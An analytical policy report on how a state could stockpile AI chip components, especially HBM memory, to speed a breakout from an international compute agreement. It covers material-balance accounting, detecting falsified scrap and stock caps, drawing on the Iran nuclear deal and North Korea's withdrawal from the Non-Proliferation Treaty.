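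A burst of 100,000 910Cs would have less than a third of the processing speed, on paper, of the largest data centre operating in late 2025. Epoch AI's totals for 2026 imply that a 910C has about 0.8 times the processing speed of an H100 on paper, so the cluster would equal roughly 80,000 H100s. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire put the largest data centre at about 275,000 H200s, which have the same processing speed as H100s. Matching it would take about 350,000 910Cs and 3.7 million stacks, and larger American sites were already under construction when McGuire wrote.

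The cluster would be large by Chinese standards. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. Each 950DT is roughly half as fast as an H100, so that is also about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

If an agreement had frozen everyone else's computing, the state's computing might be better compared with the limit it was breaking than with commercial clusters. By the calculation that Scher and colleagues used for their thresholds, 80,000 H100s would need about a day and a half to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's ceiling for a training run.

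### How realistic the rates are

Recent estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, partly because they make different assumptions about memory.

| Accelerators made by Huawei | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 300,000 | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |

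McGuire describes his high case for 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published a slightly higher number about three months earlier. He also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished accelerators for 2025, which appears to be its forecast for 2026. He was arguing against looser export controls and wanted to show that Huawei would be far behind Nvidia even under generous assumptions, so his figures are scenarios more than predictions. Epoch AI's number for 2025 now matches his high case.

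None of these totals can go straight into the formula as a flow. Only about 240,000 of Epoch AI's 1.5 million accelerators use domestic HBM, so dividing the full total by 12 would overstate the flow and suggest that China could equip a cluster of 100,000 in under a month. The 240,000 would use 1.2 million stacks a year, at four stacks each and an 80 per cent packaging yield. If that were the whole flow, memory for the example would take 10.7 months and a full stock would save eight months.

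The assumed 150,000 dies a month looks cautious. Making that many would take about 9,400 wafers a month at the 16 good dies per wafer that CSIS's sources reported for SMIC. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) relays an estimate that Chinese firms were making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, apparently per month, in early 2026 and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis had expected SMIC alone to have capacity for 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, more than twice as many. The example would need only about half of the lower figure.

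Packaging is harder to check because the companies do not publish how many accelerators they package, but the rate can be estimated from output. McGuire's figure of 400,000 accelerators in 2025 would have required 44,000 package starts a month at a 75 per cent yield, and Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 would have required 83,000 at 80 per cent. Both rates are well above the 20,800 starts a month at which a memory stock begins to save time, and the example's 50,000 lies between them.

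But most of this capacity seems to belong to SJ Semiconductor, which was founded by SMIC and the packaging firm JCET. In 2024 it had about 85 per cent of mainland China's market for packaging that puts dies and HBM side by side on an interposer. TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026) adds that one unnamed customer provided 74 per cent of SJ's revenue in the first half of 2025. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) identifies the customer as Huawei in *先進封測擴產引過剩疑慮 陸封測龍頭稱按需求規劃產能*.

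The same article reports that advanced packaging is in short supply and that new plants take two to three years to build. Li (2026), in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving*, also describes the bottleneck as moving to packaging and testing. Epoch AI, by contrast, considers packaging a Chinese strength and expects HBM to remain the limiting input through 2028. It notes, however, that its forecasts would become upper limits if packaging ran short first.

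SJ Semiconductor's accounts give some support to Li's view. Its revenue from packaging several dies together rose by only 2.6 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網, in a year when Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to nearly double. Growth could be slow because the plant is full or because orders will rise later in the year, since Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* forecast full-scale shipments of the 950PR only in the second half. The 950PR may also need simpler packaging, because its memory does not sit right beside the processor.

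The shortage may not last. *盛合晶微（688820.SH） 新股覆盖研究* (李, 2026), a Chinese broker's report, describes a three-year project to add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-die packaging. Two 910C dies and eight stacks cover at least 2,100 square millimetres, so perhaps 15 to 20 packages fit on a wafer. If the new lines were used only for 910Cs, they could start at least 240,000 packages a month. Some of the capacity will go to phone chips and other products, but using a fifth of it for 910Cs would nearly double the packaging rate in the example.

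An assessor judging China in late 2026 could therefore reasonably use 50,000 starts a month as the main case and 20,000 as the low one, and report both results. Packaging capacity also depends on whether the state breaks out openly or in secret. A government acting openly could give every packaging line in the country to accelerators, while one building in secret might have only a single small plant, and most of a large memory stock would then go unused.

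### Power and start-up work

Electricity is another input in the formula, with its own date. If the site in the example already has power, the memory stock saves 3.7 months. If the site takes four months, which Finke cites as the fastest completion of a frontier data centre so far, the cluster starts after 4.0 months instead of 6.4, and the stock saves 2.4 months. If it takes seven months, the stock saves nothing, and the accelerators stay in a warehouse until the site is ready.

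By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, 80,000 H100-equivalents need about 80 megawatts. Huawei's systems probably need more. They make up for weaker processors by using more of them, which takes considerable extra power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

The effect of start-up work depends on when it can begin. If engineers could start only after the last accelerator arrived and then needed two months, the cluster would take 8.4 months without the stock and 4.7 with it, so the stock would still save 3.7 months.

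More likely, they would begin with the first few thousand accelerators and solve most of the problems while the rest were arriving. Suppose this start-up work takes six months from the day the first 8,000 are ready. Without a stock, those 8,000 are ready after about two weeks, so start-up work ends at 6.5 months, just after the last memory arrives. With the stock, they are ready after about one week, and start-up work ends at 6.2 months. The stock therefore brings the final accelerators forward by 3.7 months but the working cluster by only about nine days.

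Six months is an assumption, but long delays with Huawei's hardware are plausible. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend accelerators but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A state that had run large Ascend clusters for years before withdrawing would need much less time, so whether its stored memory was worth anything could depend on that experience.

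### When a second stockpile is worth more than the first

The time saved by stockpiling one part depends on which other parts the state has stored, so an assessor cannot value each stock separately and add up the results. In the example with lead times, storing dies saved nothing on its own but saved four months once the state had also stored memory.

Networking parts can behave the same way. At the CloudMatrix 384's 18 transceivers per accelerator, the cluster needs 1.8 million. With zero lead times and 50,000 package starts a month, suppose the state can obtain 300,000 transceivers a month, a rate chosen only for illustration:

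| Stock held | Limiting input | Months until all inputs are ready | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Memory | 6.4 | – |
| All the transceivers | Memory | 6.4 | 0 |
| All the memory | Transceivers | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Both | Packaging | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The two stocks save 0 and 0.4 months separately but 3.7 months together, so an assessor who valued each one on its own would dismiss both.

Several inputs may be close to limiting at once. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that AI chips, optical modules and memory were all in severe shortage, according to 田 in *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」*. Xu was explaining why Huawei could not sell more abroad, and he gave no quantities. Still, his remark weakens the assumption that Chinese transceiver makers could supply a sudden build-up on their own, and it suggests that a planner who stored only memory would soon run short of another input.

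Each further stock helps only until another input runs short. If the state already has memory and transceivers in store, doubling the packaging line to 100,000 starts a month would save another 0.9 months. Dies would then be the limit, and stockpiling them too would save about two more weeks. The parts would then be ready in 1.3 months, and the state would almost certainly be waiting for its power connection or its engineers.

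## Detecting a stockpile while the agreement is in force

Stored memory draws no power and needs no special building, so satellites are unlikely to reveal it. Inspectors would have to find it mainly through bookkeeping. If they know how many memory stacks a country's packaging plants received and how many they shipped out in working accelerators, they can calculate how many should still be at the plants.

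### The material balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses material accounting to check that civilian nuclear plants are not diverting material to weapons. It compares what a plant has received with what the plant has shipped, discarded and still holds, and calls the difference "material unaccounted for". At plants that process powders and liquids, the difference is rarely zero, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. Memory stacks are easier to account for because inspectors can count them one by one.

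No AI agreement requires such an account yet. For HBM, the calculation over a year would be:

unaccounted for = stacks received − stacks in working accelerators − verified scrap − declared rise in stock

Suppose a state's packaging plants receive 1.2 million stacks in a year. They make 100,000 accelerators with eight stacks each and declare that their stock has grown by 50,000. The number of missing stacks then depends on the packaging yield, because every failed package takes eight stacks with it:

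| Packaging yield | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks received | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| In working accelerators | 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Scrapped with failed packages | 343,000 | 267,000 | 200,000 | 141,000 |
| Declared rise in stock | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **7,000** | **83,000** | **150,000** | **209,000** |

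At a 75 per cent yield, about 83,000 stacks are missing. If the true yield was 85 per cent, the same deliveries, accelerators and declared stock would leave about 209,000 missing. Published yield estimates for Huawei's accelerators range from 70 to 80 per cent, so an inspector who relied on them could calculate that anywhere from 7,000 to 150,000 stacks are missing.

This state receives 100,000 stacks a month, so a hidden stock of 83,000 would save it less than a month. But if it hid 209,000 a year, after three years it would have more than 600,000, or about six months of deliveries. That could save it up to six months if memory was the limiting input. Inspectors should therefore keep a running total of the gaps they find each year, since a single year's gap may look too small to matter.

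A gap can also appear when nobody has hidden anything. At a 75 per cent yield, the plants use about 89,000 stacks a month. If packaging takes a month and the lines were empty at the start of the year, about that many stacks would be inside unfinished packages at the end, enough to explain the whole gap of 83,000. Inspectors would need to count the unfinished packages on the lines on the same day as the stacks in the warehouse.

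### Checking the yield and the scrap

The easiest way to falsify this account is to exaggerate failures. A plant with a true yield of 85 per cent could hide all 209,000 stacks by declaring a yield of 69.6 per cent, which is close to published estimates. Inspectors should therefore count the failed packages themselves. The next table shows what they would find if the plant declared 75 per cent and actually achieved 85:

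| | Declared | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages started | 133,300 | 117,600 | 15,700 |
| Failed packages | 33,300 | 17,600 | 15,700 |
| Substrates used | 133,300 | 117,600 | 15,700 |
| Dies used | 266,700 | 235,300 | 31,400 |
| HBM stacks used | 1,066,700 | 941,200 | 125,500 |

The plant would have to show an inspector 15,700 failed packages that do not exist. It would also have to account for the substrates and dies supposedly used in them, because every package uses parts in the same proportions. An inspector who tracks memory, dies and substrates separately can check whether all three imply the same number of packages. The false failures would also leave the state with the parts it needs, in the right proportions, for another 13,300 working accelerators.

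Inspectors would have to open or X-ray a sample of the failed packages to check that they contain real memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. At the 2024 price of about $140 a stack, 209,000 stacks would cost only $29 million, so such a state could afford to put a lot of effort into making its scrap look genuine.

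If inspectors cannot count the failures, they have to estimate the yield, and each percentage point of error changes the result by about 14,000 stacks. An estimate that is typically within two points leaves an uncertainty of about 28,000 stacks. A gap of 83,000 is about three times that and deserves an investigation. If the estimate could easily be off by five points, the uncertainty is about 71,000, and estimation error could explain most or all of the same gap.

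The MIRI draft's rule on broken AI chips would help, because a plant could not write off failed packages until inspectors had certified their destruction. But a memory stack that the plant rejects before packaging is probably not an AI chip under the draft's definitions. Inspectors would need a similar rule for loose memory, or the plant could record good stacks as rejects and keep them.

Companies may resist these checks because packaging yields are trade secrets. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about inspectors in data centres, who would see little beyond the equipment they came to examine. At a packaging plant, however, inspectors need to know the number of failures, which is also what a competitor would most like to know. Inspectors could report only the size of the gap to other governments, not the yield.

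### What the state already had

An annual balance detects only changes. If a state joins the agreement with a million undeclared stacks and leaves them alone, its account will balance every year.

The MIRI draft's register of large clusters, due within 120 days, would not list loose parts. Even if the draft required countries to declare parts, inspectors would struggle to check the first declaration. For example, estimates of how much foreign HBM China still had at the end of 2025 range from almost nothing to 2.8 million stacks. The upper figure is more than 30 times the gap of 83,000 stacks.

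Finished chips are easier to trace than parts, but there are still large gaps in what is known about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch identified the buildings for only 15 per cent, though it was looking just for large sites. Memory stored in a warehouse has no published purchase announcements or building permits to follow.

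Inspectors could try to estimate the opening stock by applying the same equation to several years of past shipments and production. The estimate would be rough, because any error in the yield figure would apply to every accelerator the state has ever made. Inspectors would have a better chance if suppliers began preserving detailed records before negotiations started.

### Evidence from outside the plant

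Sellers' records are the best check on deliveries. Monitors with access to the books of the three main HBM makers could add up almost every foreign shipment. But these books list only the first buyer, and in 2024 some Chinese buyers reportedly passed memory on to Huawei. A domestic producer's records are less reliable, because a government planning to leave could order it to understate its output. Inspectors at the factory could compare those records with the number of wafers entering its HBM lines.

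Customs data offer a second count that does not depend on the seller, but the international tariff code for memory chips does not separate HBM from the memory in phones and laptops. Countries can add finer categories of their own, and parties to an agreement could promise to do so. Customs data also leave out memory that China makes for its own use, so they would become less useful as its production grew.

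Company revenues can expose an intermediary that suddenly handles far more goods than usual. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis allege that HBM continued to reach China after the December 2024 controls through companies including CoAsia Electronics and Faraday. SemiAnalysis raised the matter privately in late January 2025 and later in public. It believes the shipments then stopped, because the companies' revenues returned to normal. This is its interpretation, not a legal finding.

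The case suggests that revenue is a good warning sign for small firms but a poor one for large ones. A hundred thousand stacks at $140 each would bring in $14 million, which would stand out in the monthly accounts of a small distributor. Samsung's revenue runs to tens of billions of dollars a quarter, so even the $1 billion of memory it reportedly sold before the controls took effect could go unnoticed among its other sales. A rise in revenue can also have an innocent cause, such as a successful new product. A return to normal doesn't prove that the trade has ended, since it may have moved to another company. Patel and colleagues accept that other smuggling may continue.

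Warehouse inspections can confirm a declared stock but are unlikely to find a hidden one. A memory stack covers about 100 square millimetres and is less than a millimetre thick, so 83,000 of them would probably fit in the boot of a car, protective trays included. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, let inspectors at a former missile factory check departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Inspectors at a packaging plant would instead have to check every van and most hand luggage. They could make this easier by asking for changes to the building, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. A single entrance for parts and a locked room for scrap would help a great deal.

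Teardowns can identify a manufacturer, as TechInsights did with the TSMC dies, but they can also help inspectors estimate a stockpile. If markings on the memory show when it was made, inspectors can compare that date with the date of packaging to see how long the memory waited. In a plant that always uses its oldest memory first, the stock equals the average wait multiplied by monthly use. A six-month wait in a plant using 89,000 stacks a month implies a stock of about 530,000. Teardowns would not detect hidden memory that a state kept completely separate from the memory it put in its products.

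Whistleblowers could reveal a stock that is missing from the accounts. Falsifying scrap records would involve test engineers and bookkeepers as well as warehouse staff, and any of them might talk. But storing parts takes far fewer people than running a secret data centre. Harack and colleagues also warn that interviews and whistleblowing have severe limits when the stakes are high, because a government can employ only loyal people or keep inspectors away from those who know too much.

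Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies trace purchases of AI-relevant raw materials, chips and data centre components, and they think this could begin within a year. Satellites can find fabs and data centres but not a few crates of memory. Agencies also face what Harack and colleagues call the disclosure dilemma, since revealing what they know may reveal how they learned it. A government might be certain that a stock exists but unwilling to prove it to the other parties, though it could still tell inspectors which site to visit first.

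### Which proposals would cover loose parts

Scher and Thiergart come closest to covering a stockpile of parts. They propose that firms document the transfer and storage of components throughout the chip supply chain, and that inspectors at fabs audit inventories. They also propose tracking raw materials and component parts, which they rate as moderately feasible and one to three years away. They leave the details to future work and doubt whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

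That doubt matters less for HBM, which goes mostly into AI accelerators, than for other parts. Glass cloth goes into every kind of circuit board. Ordinary data centres install huge numbers of optical transceivers, and nobody reports the ones that fail and are thrown away. A material balance could work for memory, processor dies and finished substrates, but inspectors would have to rely on sales records and intelligence for most networking parts.

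*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes tracing components as well as chips. It takes most of its mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, so it is not independent support for the idea.

Harack and colleagues write that hardware supply chains should ideally have verification at every high-leverage point and a chain of custody, meaning a record of who held each item and when. They are mainly concerned that someone could tamper with the hardware to defeat later checks, and they describe their account as an outline of the problem, not a plan. A chain of custody designed to guard against tampering would also record where parts were, so inspectors could use it to look for stockpiles.

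Monitoring HBM factories and packaging plants under Article VI of the MIRI draft would give inspectors the numbers for a material balance, although the draft does not require them to calculate one. Inspectors would know less about what happens to memory between the factory and the plant, because a party would not have to report moving loose memory from one warehouse to another.

The MIRI draft counts memory only once it is attached to AI chips. A set of AI chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory must be in a declared facility, even if its processing speed is below the limit. At 16 gigabytes each, the 83,000 missing stacks would hold about a thousand times that amount, but the rule would not cover them while they were loose.

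Koopmanschap and Barten, who consider only AI accelerators, argue that if the tracking of new chips works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, because none can escape tracking afterwards. This holds while monitors remain in the packaging plants, since stored parts are harmless until they are assembled, but it fails once a state expels the monitors and starts packaging its stock. Inspectors therefore need to watch for stockpiled parts throughout the agreement, even if they can account for every finished chip.

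Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only three include inspections of chip factories and only two include financial intelligence, the measures most likely to reveal a stockpile of parts. Seven include on-site inspectors who monitor what chips are doing in data centres, but the stockpile would not appear there.

### Telling a reserve from preparation for breakout

Most large stocks of parts will probably be unrelated to breakout. Companies keep reserves because a missing part can stop a production line. IFP, a Washington think tank, writes that all leading American AI chips compete with Nvidia's H200 for advanced wafers, HBM or packaging, and considers it highly likely that at least one of these is in short supply in 2026. Rising prices are another reason to buy early. A Chinese company that stored HBM3E before its price rose several-fold made an excellent investment,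 regardless of its government's plans.

Fear of sanctions can lead to even larger reserves. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT stockpiled years' worth of chipmaking tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on a trade restriction list. The United States had not done so when they wrote in September 2025. An inspector who took such a stockpile as proof that CXMT planned to leave an agreement would have been wrong.

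Size is still a useful first test if the inspector compares the stock with what the plants can use. The plants in the example use 89,000 stacks a month at a 75 per cent yield, so a reserve of 270,000 would last three months. That is easy to justify when new memory takes several months to make. A stock of two million would last almost two years. If the agreement also limited how many accelerators the state could make, the owner would have to explain why it had bought memory it could not legally use before newer generations replaced it.

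An inspector should also look at what the owner does with its stock during a shortage. A company keeps a reserve to use when deliveries fall or to sell when prices are high. If its packaging lines stand idle for lack of memory while its warehouse is still full of it, somebody has probably told the company not to use the stock.

A stockpile of dies, memory and substrates in the right proportions to build accelerators is more suspicious than a large amount of one part. A business with such a set would normally package the parts and sell the accelerators, because unsold parts tie up money and lose value. A state preparing to break out would want to have the set ready. Matched sets may also have an innocent explanation, such as a collapse in demand or a production cap that the agreement imposed after the company had bought its parts.

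Failing to find matched sets of parts is weak evidence that a state isn't preparing to leave the agreement. A state whose fabs are already producing dies may need to store only memory, which saved 3.7 months on its own in the earlier example of a 100,000-accelerator cluster. That stockpile would look like a cautious manufacturer's inventory. To judge whether memory alone was dangerous, inspectors would need to know how quickly the state's fabs and packaging plants could work.

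Concealment is the strongest sign that a stockpile is meant for leaving the agreement. Once an agreement requires companies to report their stocks, undeclared warehouses and parts falsely recorded as scrap are hard to explain as ordinary prudence. Without that requirement, secrecy is weaker evidence, because companies also hide supplies from competitors, tax officials and foreign governments that might impose sanctions. The requirement would also make a false declaration a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what the stock was for.

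The hardest case is a declared reserve that lasts about six months, fits the accelerators the plant is making and does not include an unusual number of dies. In the example, it would be about 530,000 stacks, enough for 50,000 working accelerators. A careful company and a government preparing to withdraw could both hold this stock. A company could also build up the reserve honestly, and a government could decide years later to withdraw and seize it. An inspector who cannot establish the motive can still report how many months the stock would save.

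## Limiting stocks through caps, custody and notice periods

An agreement can limit how many parts a state may hold and so avoid disputes about why it is holding them. Negotiators would decide how much warning they want, calculate the largest stock compatible with it, and agree on what happens to the excess. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers did this for uranium.

### How the Iran deal limited stocks

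To make a uranium bomb, a state usually spins uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges until about 90 per cent of it is uranium-235. The time this takes depends on the state's enrichment capacity and on the amount and quality of its starting uranium (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In this respect, fabs and packaging plants resemble centrifuges, and a warehouse of parts resembles stored uranium.

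Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran's breakout time, the time it would have needed to produce enough uranium for one weapon, was two to three months. Its compliance raised this to a year, according to US officials cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. American negotiators had aimed for a year and chosen the deal's limits to achieve it. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024) notes that the deal does not mandate any breakout time. Inspectors can check limits on uranium and centrifuges by weighing and counting, but breakout time is a forecast, which they cannot measure. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise choose a cap on memory stacks to give a certain warning time, and put only the cap in the text.

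The technical rules are in EEAS's *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service. Several have a plausible equivalent for chip parts:

| Rule for Iran | Possible rule for chip parts |
|---|---|
| Hold at most 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67% | Hold at most a set number of loose HBM stacks |
| Sell the excess abroad in return for natural uranium, or dilute it | Sell, lock up or destroy the excess |
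| Store surplus centrifuges under monitoring and use them only to replace failed ones | Store surplus stacks under seal and release them only for approved production |
| Make no more of the basic centrifuge until spares fall to 500 | Accept no new stacks until the stock falls to the cap |
| Receive research-reactor fuel material about 5 kg at a time, after inspectors verify use of the last batch | Receive stacks in small lots, after inspectors verify use of the last lot |
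| Declare all rotor tubes and bellows, the centrifuges' key components, and let inspectors count and number them for 20 years | Declare all dies, stacks and finished substrates and let inspectors count them |

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to cut its centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to 6,100, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group, says Iran eliminated 98 per cent of its uranium stockpile. Monitoring took more resources. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported that its remote systems were sending 25 per cent more images and data each day, and the deal provided for 130 to 150 designated inspectors.

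Most of the surplus centrifuges went into a hall at Natanz, where Iran continued to enrich uranium, so they were nearby if Iran decided to reinstall them. To slow reinstallation, the deal also required Iran to remove pipework, valves and electrical equipment. An AI agreement could similarly require a state to take surplus packaging lines apart before storing them.

Negotiators also considered how close the stored material was to weapons grade. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Under an interim agreement before the 2015 deal, Iran diluted or converted its 20 per cent uranium, which lengthened its breakout time. By the same logic, tested dies should have a tighter cap than blank wafers, because fabrication takes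 months and the steps after it take weeks.

### Stocks and breakout time after 2018

The United States left the deal in May 2018. From July 2019, the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding some of the deal's limits, and the expansion that followed shortened Iran's breakout time, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). In March 2022, a US official put the breakout time at as little as one week. In early 2023, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, said it was under two weeks, down from 12 months in 2018, as the International Business Times reported in *Iran Can Make Material For One Nuclear Bomb In Just 12 Days*. In May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week".

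According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), US officials thought that returning to the limits would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but not back to the full 12 months, because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges. A state that improved its packaging yield while an AI agreement was suspended would also keep that knowledge after the limits resumed.

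These estimates cover the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb, not to build the weapon. They also seem to assume that Iran would use its declared plants, although the Congressional Research Service thinks it would probably use secret ones. An estimate of when a state could have enough accelerators would have the same two weaknesses. The state would still have to get its cluster working, and it might package the parts at an unknown site.

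About 32 months passed between the first verified violations and the one-week estimate. The cap contributed to this delay because Iran had to rebuild its stock almost from nothing. But Iran expanded in stages and used each stage as leverage in negotiations, so a government determined to break out could have moved faster.

Iran stopped giving inspectors access to its main nuclear sites after Israel and the United States bombed several of them in June 2025. By November 2026 the IAEA could not verify the location of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The total is about 45 times the deal's limit of 300 kg of uranium gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports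 that the agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. The agency knew how much uranium Iran had from near-daily inspections before the strikes, but it could not use them to determine where the material went afterwards.

### Where the comparison fails

The strict cap on Iran's uranium did little harm to its civilian nuclear industry, because fuel assemblies from Russia for Russian-supplied reactors did not count towards the 300 kg limit. Iran could therefore run its nuclear power plant without a large stock of its own. A packaging plant, however, needs a steady supply of memory, and a cap set too low would stop work whenever a delivery was late.

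Iran could make its excess uranium harmless without destroying its value, by diluting it or exchanging it for natural uranium. A state cannot dilute memory stacks, so it can only use them, send them away, lock them up or scrap them. Stored stacks also lose value as newer generations replace them, so their owner would lose money while waiting for permission to use them.

Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much uranium one bomb requires, but there is no comparable number of accelerators for a dangerous AI system, and better algorithms could make any limit negotiators chose too high. Uranium work also leaves traces that inspectors can find by swabbing surfaces, and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal confined enrichment to one site. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) leaves no such traces, and many companies hold it, so a cap on HBM would depend more on complete records than the deal's uranium cap did.

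### Converting a warning time into a cap

Negotiators can calculate a cap by rearranging the earlier formula for time saved:

largest permitted stock = memory needed for the cluster − memory arriving during the warning time

Suppose an agreement allows a state to make 100,000 accelerators a year, each with eight memory stacks. At a 75 per cent packaging yield, this licensed production uses 1.07 million stacks a year, or about 20,500 a week. The other parties want six months' warning before the state could build another 100,000 accelerators, which would also take 1.07 million stacks. If the state's memory factories could supply 166,667 stacks a month after withdrawal, or a million in six months, the agreement would have to cap its stock at about 67,000 stacks, roughly three weeks of licensed production.

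The factories would probably need time to speed up, because licensed production uses only 89,000 stacks a month and new wafers take months to finish. The table compares factories that reach full speed at once with factories that stay at 89,000 stacks a month for the first four months:

| Warning time wanted | Cap if factories reach full speed at once | Cap if they need four months |
|---|---|---|
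| 4 months | 400,000 stacks (20 weeks) | 711,000 stacks (35 weeks) |
| 5 months | 233,000 (11 weeks) | 544,000 (27 weeks) |
| 6 months | 67,000 (3 weeks) | 378,000 (18 weeks) |
| 7 months | Not possible | 211,000 (10 weeks) |
| 8 months | Not possible | 44,000 (2 weeks) |

Even if the state began with no memory in stock, the factories could supply the whole cluster in 6.4 months at full speed. If 50,000 accelerators were already dangerous, the factories would need only 3.2 months, and no cap on stocks could provide more warning than that. To get more warning, the parties would also have to limit factories or packaging lines. The Iran deal limited both centrifuges and uranium for the same reason.

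The calculation assumes that the state has every other part ready, which is a sensible worst case for setting a limit. It should also use the highest plausible packaging yield. If the yield were really 85 per cent, a cap of 67,000 stacks would give 5.2 months' warning instead of six.

The rule must say whether stacks inside unfinished packages count toward the cap. A plant with about 89,000 stacks on its lines at any time could exceed a cap of 67,000 just by operating normally.

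### Four ways to apply a limit

The next table compares four types of limit with a six-month reserve of 533,000 stacks that the state can use freely. It assumes that memory factories reach full speed at once and, except in the last row, that plants can start 50,000 packages a month.

| Rule | Months to 100,000 accelerators | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month reserve, no limit | 3.2 | – | – |
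| Cap of four weeks of licensed production | 5.9 | Late deliveries stop production | The state hides parts |
| Six-month reserve under joint seal at home | 3.2 after the state breaks the seal | Guards, cameras and inspectors | The state seizes the reserve |
| Four weeks at home, the rest of the reserve abroad | 5.9 | Dependence on the host country | The host withholds the parts, or returns them too readily |
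| Two-week lots, with at most two in the country | 5.9 | Frequent inspections | A domestic factory ignores the rule |
| Packaging limited to 22,200 starts a month | 6.0 | Closing existing lines | The state hides or converts packaging lines |

A cap set in weeks of licensed production is the simplest rule to write and adjusts automatically if the licence grows. In the example, cutting the reserve from six months to four weeks adds 2.7 months of warning. But a larger licence permits a larger stock, so the agreement should also set a maximum number of stacks.

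If a reserve with an unclear purpose is kept at home under a joint seal, its owner cannot touch it without alerting the other parties, though the seal does not slow a breakout. Inspectors might learn of a seizure within hours, which would leave the full 3.2 months to respond. Without the seal, the state could start packaging the reserve secretly and use up part of that time.

Storage abroad adds real delay because the state cannot seize stocks outside its territory. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues similarly suggest keeping AI infrastructure in a third country, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the agreement. Memory would be much easier to move than a data centre.

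Delivery in small lots works best against a state that imports all its memory. When that state withdraws from the agreement, deliveries stop, and two lots would hold enough memory for only about 7,700 working accelerators, compared with 50,000 for a six-month reserve. The rule is weaker against a state with its own HBM factories, because the government could order them to keep delivering after the inspectors left.

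A limit on packaging capacity also restricts how quickly a state can use parts that inspectors never found. At 22,200 starts a month, the state would need six months to make 100,000 working accelerators, no matter how much memory and how many dies it had hidden. That limit still allows twice the capacity that licensed production requires. To comply, the state in the example would have to dismantle more than half of its packaging lines, a slightly smaller share than the two-thirds of its centrifuges that Iran gave up.

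The annual production limit that the MIRI draft allows would leave spare capacity in place, so a country could make 100,000 accelerators a year on lines capable of 450,000. The draft already defines chipmaking equipment to include packaging tools, so negotiators could limit installed tools without inventing a new category.

Packaging limits also have weaknesses. Lines that package phone chips might be able to switch to accelerators, and raising yield from 75 to 90 per cent would cut the six months to five. A sensible agreement would probably combine a packaging limit with a moderate cap on parts, because the limit would slow a state that had hidden parts and the cap would leave a hidden packaging line with fewer parts to use.

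### What stored material does to a notice period

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it kept about 8,000 used reactor fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, in sealed storage monitored by IAEA inspectors.

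North Korea removed the seals in December 2002 and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of its earlier notice period remained. It later claimed to have finished reprocessing the rods by the end of June, though outsiders could not confirm the date. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

The stored rods let North Korea skip the slow step of running a reactor to make new plutonium. Even if it had respected the full three-month notice period, it could have started reprocessing in April and probably had its plutonium by the autumn. Other governments learned almost immediately that North Korea had broken the seals, but they did not agree on a response that would stop the reprocessing.

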